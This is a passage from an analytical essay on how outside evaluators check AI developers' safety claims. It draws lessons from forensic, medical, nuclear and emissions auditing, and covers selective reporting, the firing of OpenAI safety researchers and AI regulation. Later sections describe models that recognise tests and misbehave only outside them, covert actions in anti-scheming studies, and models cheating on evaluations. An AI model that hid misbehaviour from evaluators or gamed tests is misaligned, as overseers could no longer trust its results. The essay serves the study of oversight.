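Later work puts more weight on why the first person failed. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which covers a related method, argues that dependence between larger pieces of work comes from a shared mindset. If the first error was a slip by someone who understood the situation, a second error is no more likely than usual. If it came from a wrong understanding, the error will probably persist until new information changes that understanding. A different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee such a change, because a whole organisation can share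 the same mindset. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has similar guidance, which models how one failure changes the context for the next action.

On this view, an evaluator has no special reason to repeat a slip, such as a bug in the developer's scoring software. But the evaluator can absorb a mindset, such as the belief that 40 puzzles represent real attacks, just by reading the report.

### Fingerprint examiners

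Forensic laboratories routinely have a second examiner verify a fingerprint identification. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Five examiners wrongly matched prints from different people, making six such errors, a rate of 0.1%. Examiners made the opposite error far more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs that did match, and 85% of the examiners did this at least once.

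Because many examiners saw the same pairs without knowing each other's answers, Ulery and colleagues could work out what blind verification would have caught. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner would have caught all six. A second examiner would also have caught most of the wrong exclusions, but not all, presumably because some pairs were hard for everyone. The study didn't include examiners who knew the first answer, so it can't show how many errors such examiners would have missed.

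The best-known failure of informed verification is the case of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. After the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, the FBI matched his print to one on a bag of detonators. A second FBI examiner, a unit chief and an outside examiner appointed by the court all agreed. The Spanish police correctly identified the print as belonging to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released after two weeks in custody.

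The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and noted that the FBI's verifier had known about the first examiner's identification. A blind verifier might have made the same mistake, because the two prints were unusually similar. The review also found that examiners had begun to see features in the Madrid print because they had seen them in Mayfield's. The Spanish police rejected the match in April 2004 although they knew that the FBI had made it, and the FBI then sent an examiner to Madrid to argue its case. So an outside checker can disagree with a known result, but it helps if the checker's organisation doesn't answer to the first one.

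*Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes an experiment that used Mayfield's case. Five experienced examiners each received a pair of prints that they had judged a match about five years earlier, but were told that it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and only one still called them a match. The sample was very small and there was no control group, but examiners don't normally change their minds this often. When Ulery and colleagues (2012) showed examiners the same pairs again after several months, the examiners repeated 89% of their identifications. However, the false story about Mayfield is a much stronger hint than a colleague's routine result, so the experiment shows that experts can be swayed but gives little evidence of how much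 an ordinary report would sway them.

### Mammograms and medicines

Breast cancer screening provides a direct comparison of blind and informed second checks. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading at digital screening mammography* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) studied screening in the south of the country between 2009 and 2011, where the second radiologist knew the first one's decision only in alternate months. The programme referred a woman for further tests if either radiologist recommended them.

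| | Second reader blind | Second reader informed |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women referred | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of cancers found | 83% | 76% |
| False alarms | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Blind reading found a significantly higher share of cancers when any cancer that appeared in the two years after screening was counted as missed, although chance could explain the difference in cancers found per 1,000 women. Blind reading also caused about four more false alarms per 1,000 women, or roughly four for each additional cancer found. Many people would accept that many false alarms to find one more cancer that could kill.

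A companion study, *Discrepant screening mammography assessments at blinded and non-blinded double reading* (2015), looked at disagreements between the two radiologists. These disagreements accounted for 57% of referrals when the second reader was blind but only 29% when the second reader was informed. This fits the idea that knowing a result discourages dissent, but part of the drop may have occurred because informed readers who disagreed with a referral couldn't prevent it and so had little reason to record their disagreement.

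The study also calculated what would have happened if a third radiologist had settled the disagreements. With blind reading, referrals would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.2%, but the share of cancers found would have dropped from 83% to 76%, about the same as with informed reading. Blinding produced more warnings from only one radiologist, and it helped because the programme acted on them. A company that blinds its evaluator but lets managers overrule any warning the developer doesn't share could lose that benefit.

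The evidence that a second check prevents medication errors in hospitals is much weaker, even though many hospitals require one. In *Double checking the administration of medicines*, Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) found one trial in which two nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, compared with 2.98 for a single nurse. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support or reject double checking. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and reached much the same conclusion. They also criticized most of the studies for not establishing whether the second check was truly independent.

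A second check that is supposed to be independent often isn't. Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Most of the required double checks were "primed" (the first nurse told the second what to expect), and few were independent. The required checks weren't clearly associated with fewer errors, but there were too few independent checks to show whether blinding would have helped. The study does suggest that a rule requiring an independent check may produce only a quick confirmation unless someone makes sure the second checker starts from scratch.

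### Why an evaluator might want the report first

A radiologist needs only the mammogram and can read it quickly. But an evaluator with four days to test a model has to choose what to test, and the developer's report can help it choose well.

Suppose cyber capability has ten areas, such as web applications and industrial control systems. The hypothetical developer's 40 tasks cover eight of them well and omit two, and the evaluator has time to test four. If the evaluator knows which areas the developer omitted, it can test both and still have time to repeat two others. If it picks four areas at random, it has only a 13% chance of including both omitted areas and a one-in-three chance of missing both. The informed evaluator will find more of what the developer missed, unless reading the report badly distorts the evaluator's work.

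However, the evaluator needs only the list of tasks to target its check, and the developer could provide that without any scores or conclusions. The list may still narrow the evaluator's idea of what a cyberattack looks like, but it doesn't reveal the developer's result. With only the list, the evaluator could do much of the targeting with less anchoring to that result.

Some weak points are visible only in the results. If the model solved several hard tasks but failed every easy one that required a web browser, the browser was probably broken. If it scored just under the threshold, the evaluator should put more effort into elicitation. Spotting an obvious mistake in the results may also make an evaluator more willing to question the rest. For a short audit that can't repeat much of the developer's work, withholding the results throughout would probably do more harm than good.

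### Recording findings first and reading afterwards

An evaluator can get some of both benefits by recording its own findings before reading the developer's report. It then uses the report to look for things it missed, and notes any change to its original findings separately, with the reason. The basic idea has had at least one relevant test.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had an AI agent write three small software services and tests for them. They planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and measured how many the tests detected. They then had a second AI agent, built on the same model but without access to the first agent's conversation or tests, write its own tests. The second agent worked from the written specification alone, from the specification and the program together, or from the specification first and the program afterwards. In the last case,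 it couldn't change its first tests after seeing the program.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected, average over five runs |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Second agent, specification only | 90.6% |
| Second agent, specification and program together | 93.7% |
| Second agent, specification first, then program | 95.4% |

Sion and April had preregistered only the comparison between the top and bottom rows, and that difference was statistically significant. The gain from showing the agent the specification first is much less certain. In a later rescoring that corrected a fault in the experiment, the agent that saw the specification first detected 221 out of 230, while the one that saw everything at once detected 219 and used far fewer tokens; the first agent used about 65% more. Most of the improvement seems to have come from having a second agent.

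The order in which agents saw the specification and the program may have affected the questions they raised more than the faults they found. Sion and April deliberately left some points in one specification open, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. Agents of the same model that started from the specification alone noticed this in eight of ten runs. The agent that saw the program from the start never did, perhaps because the program already contained an answer. But an agent from another company also started with the specification and never raised the question, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

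The experiment is only loosely analogous to an audit, because the second agent saw the program it was checking but not the first agent's test results. It therefore tests whether seeing the product too early narrows a check, rather than the effect of knowing someone else's verdict.

The experiment does show why the evaluator shouldn't stop after recording its findings. All the final programs were correct, but in the specification-first arrangement, the second agent's tests would have blocked 14 of 15. Six of these false alarms came entirely from a fault in how the researchers' software ran some tests, which made them fail on every program. The first agent pointed this out in one run. With the fault fixed, the tests would still have blocked eight correct programs. That number fell to two after Sion and April removed the remaining invalid tests. An outside evaluator can make similar mistakes,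 and the developer is often best placed to notice them.

An evaluator that reads the developer's report after finishing its own check can still weaken a correct finding. In Siddique's model, the engineer is reluctant to maintain a dissent even after working first. Suppose an AI model solved 15 of 30 tasks in the evaluator's test, and the evaluator decides after reading the report that its harness was too generous. The evaluator may be right, and if it has to publish both the original finding and the reason for withdrawing it, readers can judge. Without a record of the original finding, they would never learn of the disagreement.

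The evaluator's record has to be specific to be useful. An entry like "some concerns about cyber capability" fits almost anything the developer might report, so the evaluator can later claim to have agreed all along. A score, a judgment about the threshold and a list of what the evaluator didn't test would be harder to reinterpret. The evaluator should also deposit the record with someone else, or at least give it a date that others can verify.

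Even then, the evaluator will rarely be completely blind. If the developer asks for a test two weeks before a planned release, the evaluator can guess that the company thinks the model is safe enough to release. Recording an initial judgment first can keep the 40 scores and the developer's reasoning from influencing it, but it can't hide the conclusion the company expects.

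## What if the developer, the auditor or the model misleads?

A developer that could lose a release over one high score has a motive to falsify or hide it. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission for its next audit has a motive to be lenient. The model may also behave better in tests than in real use. Deception is harder to deal with than error because a deceiver can adapt to the check. If developers know which results an evaluator always reruns, they can falsify the others. Nobody seems to have caught a leading AI developer inventing a safety result, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

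### Random re-testing

Suppose four of the hypothetical developer's 40 reported results are false, and the evaluator reruns ten that it picks at random. The chance of picking none of the four is the number of ways to choose ten results from the 36 true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose ten from all 40:

C(36,10) / C(40,10) = (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

The evaluator therefore finds at least one false result about 70% of the time. It would need 17 reruns to reach 90% and 21 to reach 95%. These figures assume that rerunning a false result always exposes it. If a rerun exposes a false result only half the time, an evaluator who does ten reruns finds at least one about 42% of the time.

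Whether this deters a dishonest developer depends on the stakes. Let *V* be what the developer gains from an undetected false report, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance of detection. A false report is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average, and it doesn't pay if

*p* ≥ *V*/(*V* + *L*).

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive a similar condition for AI agents that send each other claims. They add a term for the difference in cost between writing a false report and an honest one, but it has the wrong sign. Their inequality requires more detection when lying costs more, though less would then be enough to deter it.

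The number of false results matters a great deal:

| False results among 40 | Chance that ten random reruns find one | Smallest loss that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3 times the gain |
| 2 | 44% | 1.3 times the gain |
| 4 | 70% | 0.43 times the gain |
| 8 | 92% | 0.08 times the gain |

Random re-testing works well against large-scale fabrication. But if one test decides whether the model crosses the threshold, the developer only has to lie about that test, and the penalty needed to deter one lie is seven times as large as the penalty needed to deter four.

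The evaluator can improve its odds by rerunning the decisive results more often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who exaggerate their claims to get a payment such as a welfare benefit. Its recommended audit policies make the most tempting lies about equally unattractive, so if the penalties are similar, claims that bring larger payments get more audits. For the hypothetical developer, this means the evaluator should be more likely to rerun results just under the threshold. The other results still need some chance of a rerun, or the developer will lie about those instead.

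The penalty needed to deter lying also depends on when the check happens. In Bańka and Chudziak's formula, a liar who is caught never receives *V*, which fits a check before release. In the model used by Das and colleagues, a liar receives the payment and then pays a penalty if an audit exposes the lie, which is closer to a check on an AI model that has been on sale for months. Lying then stops being profitable only if *p* ≥ *V*/*L*. With a 70% chance of detection, the loss has to be at least 1.43 times the gain, compared with 0.43 times when a caught liar never receives *V*.

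These formulas treat the company as one person who weighs costs, but the employee who changes a score may earn a bonus while the company bears the loss, so a large fine won't necessarily deter the employee. Bańka and Chudziak also ran a simulation in which one AI agent proposed trades and another audited its claims. Few bad trades got through however often the second agent audited, so it's hard to tell how much the audits contributed.

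A severe penalty also puts honest developers at risk, because scores vary by chance. If each honest result has a 5% chance of looking false when somebody reruns it, ten reruns will produce at least one false accusation about 40% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to tolerate small differences, which lets a dishonest developer misreport its scores by up to that amount. Before accusing anyone, an evaluator should compare the reported score with the original transcripts.

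### Tests the developer never declared

Suppose the developer ran 60 evaluations and accurately reported only the 40 with the most reassuring results. The evaluator can rerun all 40 and find nothing wrong. The chance of detecting the omission is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

The developer can also hide repeated runs of the same test. Suppose the model solves 15 of the 40 cyber tasks on average, which is the threshold. If the developer runs the set five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will typically be 11 or 12. An evaluator who reruns the set once has a little under a 50% chance of also getting a score below 15, which would seem to confirm the report.

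*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers. The site allowed private testing and let developers choose which scores to publish, so Meta did not have to falsify anything. The ranking did not measure safety, but a developer could choose which safety results to publish in the same way.

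A complete log would expose the selection. If the testing software records every run, and nobody can delete an entry, the evaluator can compare the log with the report and ask about the missing 20. It can also take its random sample from the log. But the evaluator may struggle to tell whether the log is complete, because an employee could run a test on a machine that doesn't record anything. The evaluator could look for gaps by comparing the log with other evidence, such as a separate record of how much computing the company used to run the model.

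If the model can break into servers, an independent evaluator with a good harness may discover this without the log, even if the developer hid 20 results. But a high score on the evaluator's test doesn't show that the developer hid anything, because the developer's own tests may have been worse. Someone deciding whether to trust the developer's next report still needs the log.

### How nuclear inspectors check declarations

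The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking declarations that may be false. Under its safeguards agreements, the operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of the plant's uranium and plutonium, and the government sends the figures to the IAEA. For each part of a plant, the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. The difference is called material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and equipment.

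An operator could remove two kilograms of plutonium and still record them as part of the stock, and these accounts would balance. So inspectors also count and weigh containers themselves, measure radiation, and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories, then compare their results with the operator's figures for the same containers. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits.

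Inspectors can't measure everything, so they sample. A standard approximation for the number of items to check is

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)),

where *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number that the operator would have to falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. With 40 items, four of them false, and a 30% chance of missing them, the formula gives about ten, as in the AI example.

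The IAEA bases *d* on roughly how much material someone might need for a bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. If each container holds 2 kg, the operator has to falsify at least four to divert that much. AI testing has no such minimum, since one false score can be enough to mislead.

An inspector's own measurements can expose an incomplete declaration, as they did in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA samples indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but did not show how much was undeclared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

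Inspectors in Iraq regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre, but only after the Gulf War of 1991 did they discover a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same site. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations. The agency also began to test dust for traces of nuclear material, which can reveal undeclared work.

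AI evaluators have a harder task than nuclear inspectors in one respect, because a company can delete a test result, whereas missing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts or a trace somewhere. Records of computing use may show that someone ran the model for a week, but not what the tests found.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Inspectors can also deceive, particularly if the company they inspect pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to choose and pay an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

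The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 factories for the new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then re-measured about a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors, and the researchers re-measured some of those factories' emissions too.

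Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot, but re-measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't only due to the new system attracting more honest people.

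The factories also polluted less when the auditors told the truth. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect the company's behaviour as well as the report's accuracy. But the reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or re-measurement mattered most.

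Leading AI evaluators have already dealt with part of this problem. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

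However, AI companies can offer other things that evaluators want. They have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which they sell AI use, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could also stop inviting an evaluator that causes trouble. The researchers in Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their own auditors, but CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose theirs. The possibility that a developer will buy an evaluator creates another conflict of interest. Zvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire apparently turned it down.

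### Who may publish what

Even an honest evaluator can leave the public with a misleading picture if the developer controls what the evaluator publishes. CNA cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations and is now developing three tiers of access, with SecureBio in the lowest and METR in the highest. OpenAI has agreed to different terms with each evaluator. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

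| Evaluator and developer | Publication terms |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

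Under its terms, Transluce could not publish a finding about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it were Transluce's most worrying result. The full report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentions an unreported test and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will similarly report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights discourage a company from withholding information, because readers may suspect the worst when they learn of a refusal. They work less well if the company refuses so often that nobody can tell whether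 it is withholding an ordinary trade secret or a dangerous result.

The gain from a favourable report can also be large. NDTV reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the same month that METR published its assessment of how fast the company's research was speeding up. This timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic misled METR. *V* is probably higher just before a company goes public than at almost any other time, so the penalty for deception should be larger then.

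### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees who speak to evaluators raise the chance of detection, since they may know about a test the report left out. In October 2026, three safety researchers at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had fired them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

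OpenAI says it fired them because an internal investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, adds OpenAI's claims that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

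The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

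The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, a news site published design details of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face investigation and later hired. They asked to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, a private messaging app, and found that some researchers had set their messages to disappear.

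OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

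Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and the researchers could have broken a rule while doing useful work with METR. But whichever account is correct, employees who can't tell which conversations are safe may avoid evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, though he is involved in the dispute and isn't a neutral source.

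The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, although Mother Jones points out that its scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The agreement with Apollo Research is more worrying for employees. According to Boise State Public Radio, if someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under this rule, an employee can't reveal a hidden test to Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

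### A car that recognised the test

Independent auditors can still get the wrong answer if the product can detect that it is being tested. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They tested the cars in a laboratory, then on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

Both Volkswagens passed the official laboratory test. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments or road conditions could not easily explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

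The cause was software that detected tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on during them. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models, Volkswagen admitted the deception, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide.

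An auditor who reviewed Volkswagen's laboratory data would have found accurate figures. An independent laboratory that repeated the official test would have obtained the same figures, however honest and well paid its staff. The road test worked because it measured the cars outside the conditions of the official test. But it showed only that something was wrong, and establishing why took more than a year of further tests and pressure.

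An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to fail at tasks that resemble well-known evaluations, or by sending the evaluator a safer version than the one it releases. The evaluator can guard against a substitution by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two versions. It can also buy access as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer, and repeat some of its tests on the released model.

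### Models that recognise tests

A model might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. This could happen because developers reward models for behaving well in training, and many training tasks resemble safety tests. Apollo Research lists such evaluation awareness among the main reasons that testing a finished model isn't enough.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from both and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

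There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the training also made o3 more likely to reason that it was being tested, and it took fewer covert actions when it reasoned this way. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

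Anthropic reports a similar finding in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). When the company suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. Apollo Research's later work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over the user's instructions as training continues.

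Evaluation awareness has already prevented an outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in its first tests. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought the results were weak evidence either way. Designing better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

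Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. The developer and an evaluator each run 200 tests of their own design:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Chance that neither party sees any |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 82% |

In the last case, the parties will probably agree that the model is safe, even if they are honest and share no data, tools or staff. An evaluator who instead reads the developer's transcripts will see the same good behaviour. Doubling the number of tests would reduce the 82% only to 67%. Recognition is a common cause of correlated misses and lies in the model, so adding another evaluator with the same kind of test does little to remove it.

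Today's models don't seem to hide their misbehaviour this consistently, given how often METR and AISI have caught them cheating in tests. Evaluation awareness may also cause false alarms, because a model that thinks a scenario is artificial might do something it would avoid if real people could suffer. So the evidence gives more reason to distrust very good results from obviously artificial tests than to assume that every well-behaved model is pretending.

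The closest equivalent of the road test is to examine what models do in real work. Apollo Research will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use, and METR will search the records of the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful actions. A model is less likely to treat its task as a test when it is fixing an engineer's program. But the records come from the developer, so an evaluator who uses them to catch a deceptive model has to trust the developer more.

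Evaluators also depend on what models write down. Apollo Research could tell that Opus 4.6 suspected a test only because the model mentioned it. The dismissed OpenAI researchers had warned about new model designs that might reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. A model like that could recognise a test without any sign of it in the transcript.

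## Which kind of check do current laws and commitments require?

No law in force requires every leading AI developer to let outsiders test its models. The European Commission can test a model itself, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have outsiders test their models, with two exceptions. Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will mainly examine whether the company follows its own safety rules. Elsewhere, the developer largely decides whether to have an outside check and what kind.

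As of December 2026, the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are in force, and so is California's SB 53, which sets out what developers must publish. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 have become law, but their rules on auditors start between 2028 and 2029. The EU Code is voluntary, as is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

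| Instrument | What does the outsider do? | What triggers the check? | Who chooses and pays? | What follows from a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Runs its own tests | The developer's risk assessment, with two exceptions | Developer | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Examines the developer's documents | A request from the Commission | The Commission does the work | The Commission can test the model |
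| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Tests the model | Inadequate documents or a possible systemic risk | Commission | The Commission can demand changes or withdrawal |
| Illinois SB 315 | Examines the developer's compliance | The calendar: once a year | Developer | The auditor reports it, and the state can seek a fine |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Whatever the developer arranges | Developer's choice | Developer | Nothing specific |
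| California SB 813 | Either kind of check | Developer's choice | Developer | Nothing automatic, but a court can consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Examines internal controls | Another law or the developer's choice | Usually the developer | The auditor describes the deficiency to the developer |
| White House accord | Either kind of check | The company's pledge | Company | Nothing binding |
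| FRONTIER Act bill | Checks the developer against government standards | The developer opts in | Developer, from a licensed list | The developer gets no certificate |

The last row gives the terms of a model that the policy nonprofit Fathom promotes. Fathom helped draft the bill, but Congress could choose different terms.

### Europe

The Code covers models that might pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model, as well as evaluating it itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, lists the access these evaluators should get, including the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can do their own elicitation. The outside evaluation is a parallel check, and no other instrument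 in the table commits developers to commissioning one.

One exception applies if the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already gone through the process. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on comparable benchmark scores and on how similar the two models are. Suppose the hypothetical developer's previous model also solved 12 of the 40 cyber tasks and an outsider found it safe. The developer could argue that the new model is similarly safe and skip the outside test, although a better harness would have shown that the new model can solve 20. An outside evaluator would have produced independent evidence, but the decision to call one depended on the developer's own results.

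The other exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

The Code's lead drafters call it a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A company that doesn't sign must still evaluate its models under the Act, but it can propose another way to do so. NPR therefore describes outside evaluation in the EU as a recommendation, which is accurate for developers in general, though signatories have promised more.

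The Commission's powers apply whether or not a developer has signed a commitment. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This is a sequential check, and the Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can request access to the model through a remote connection or other technical means, including source code.

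Article 92 allows an evaluation on two grounds. The first is that the documents obtained under Article 91 were not enough to assess compliance. If the hypothetical developer hands over 40 neat results and a complete explanation, the AI Office may have no reason to go further on this ground, even if the report is wrong. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The panel could base its alert on an incident or on someone else's tests, so this ground can lead to a parallel check even when the developer's documents show no problems.

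The EU also has the strongest powers to respond to a disagreement. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use them.

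### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets its danger thresholds, tests for them and responds when a model crosses one. Every year an auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the framework and with the law's other rules on publication. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

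The law requires a weaker check than that description suggests, because the auditor does not have to run its own tests or judge whether the developer's threshold is sensible. Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework promises 40 cyber evaluations and sets the threshold at 15. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the evaluations, got a score of 12 and informed the right managers. The company would then have complied, even if none of the 40 tasks resembles a real attack.

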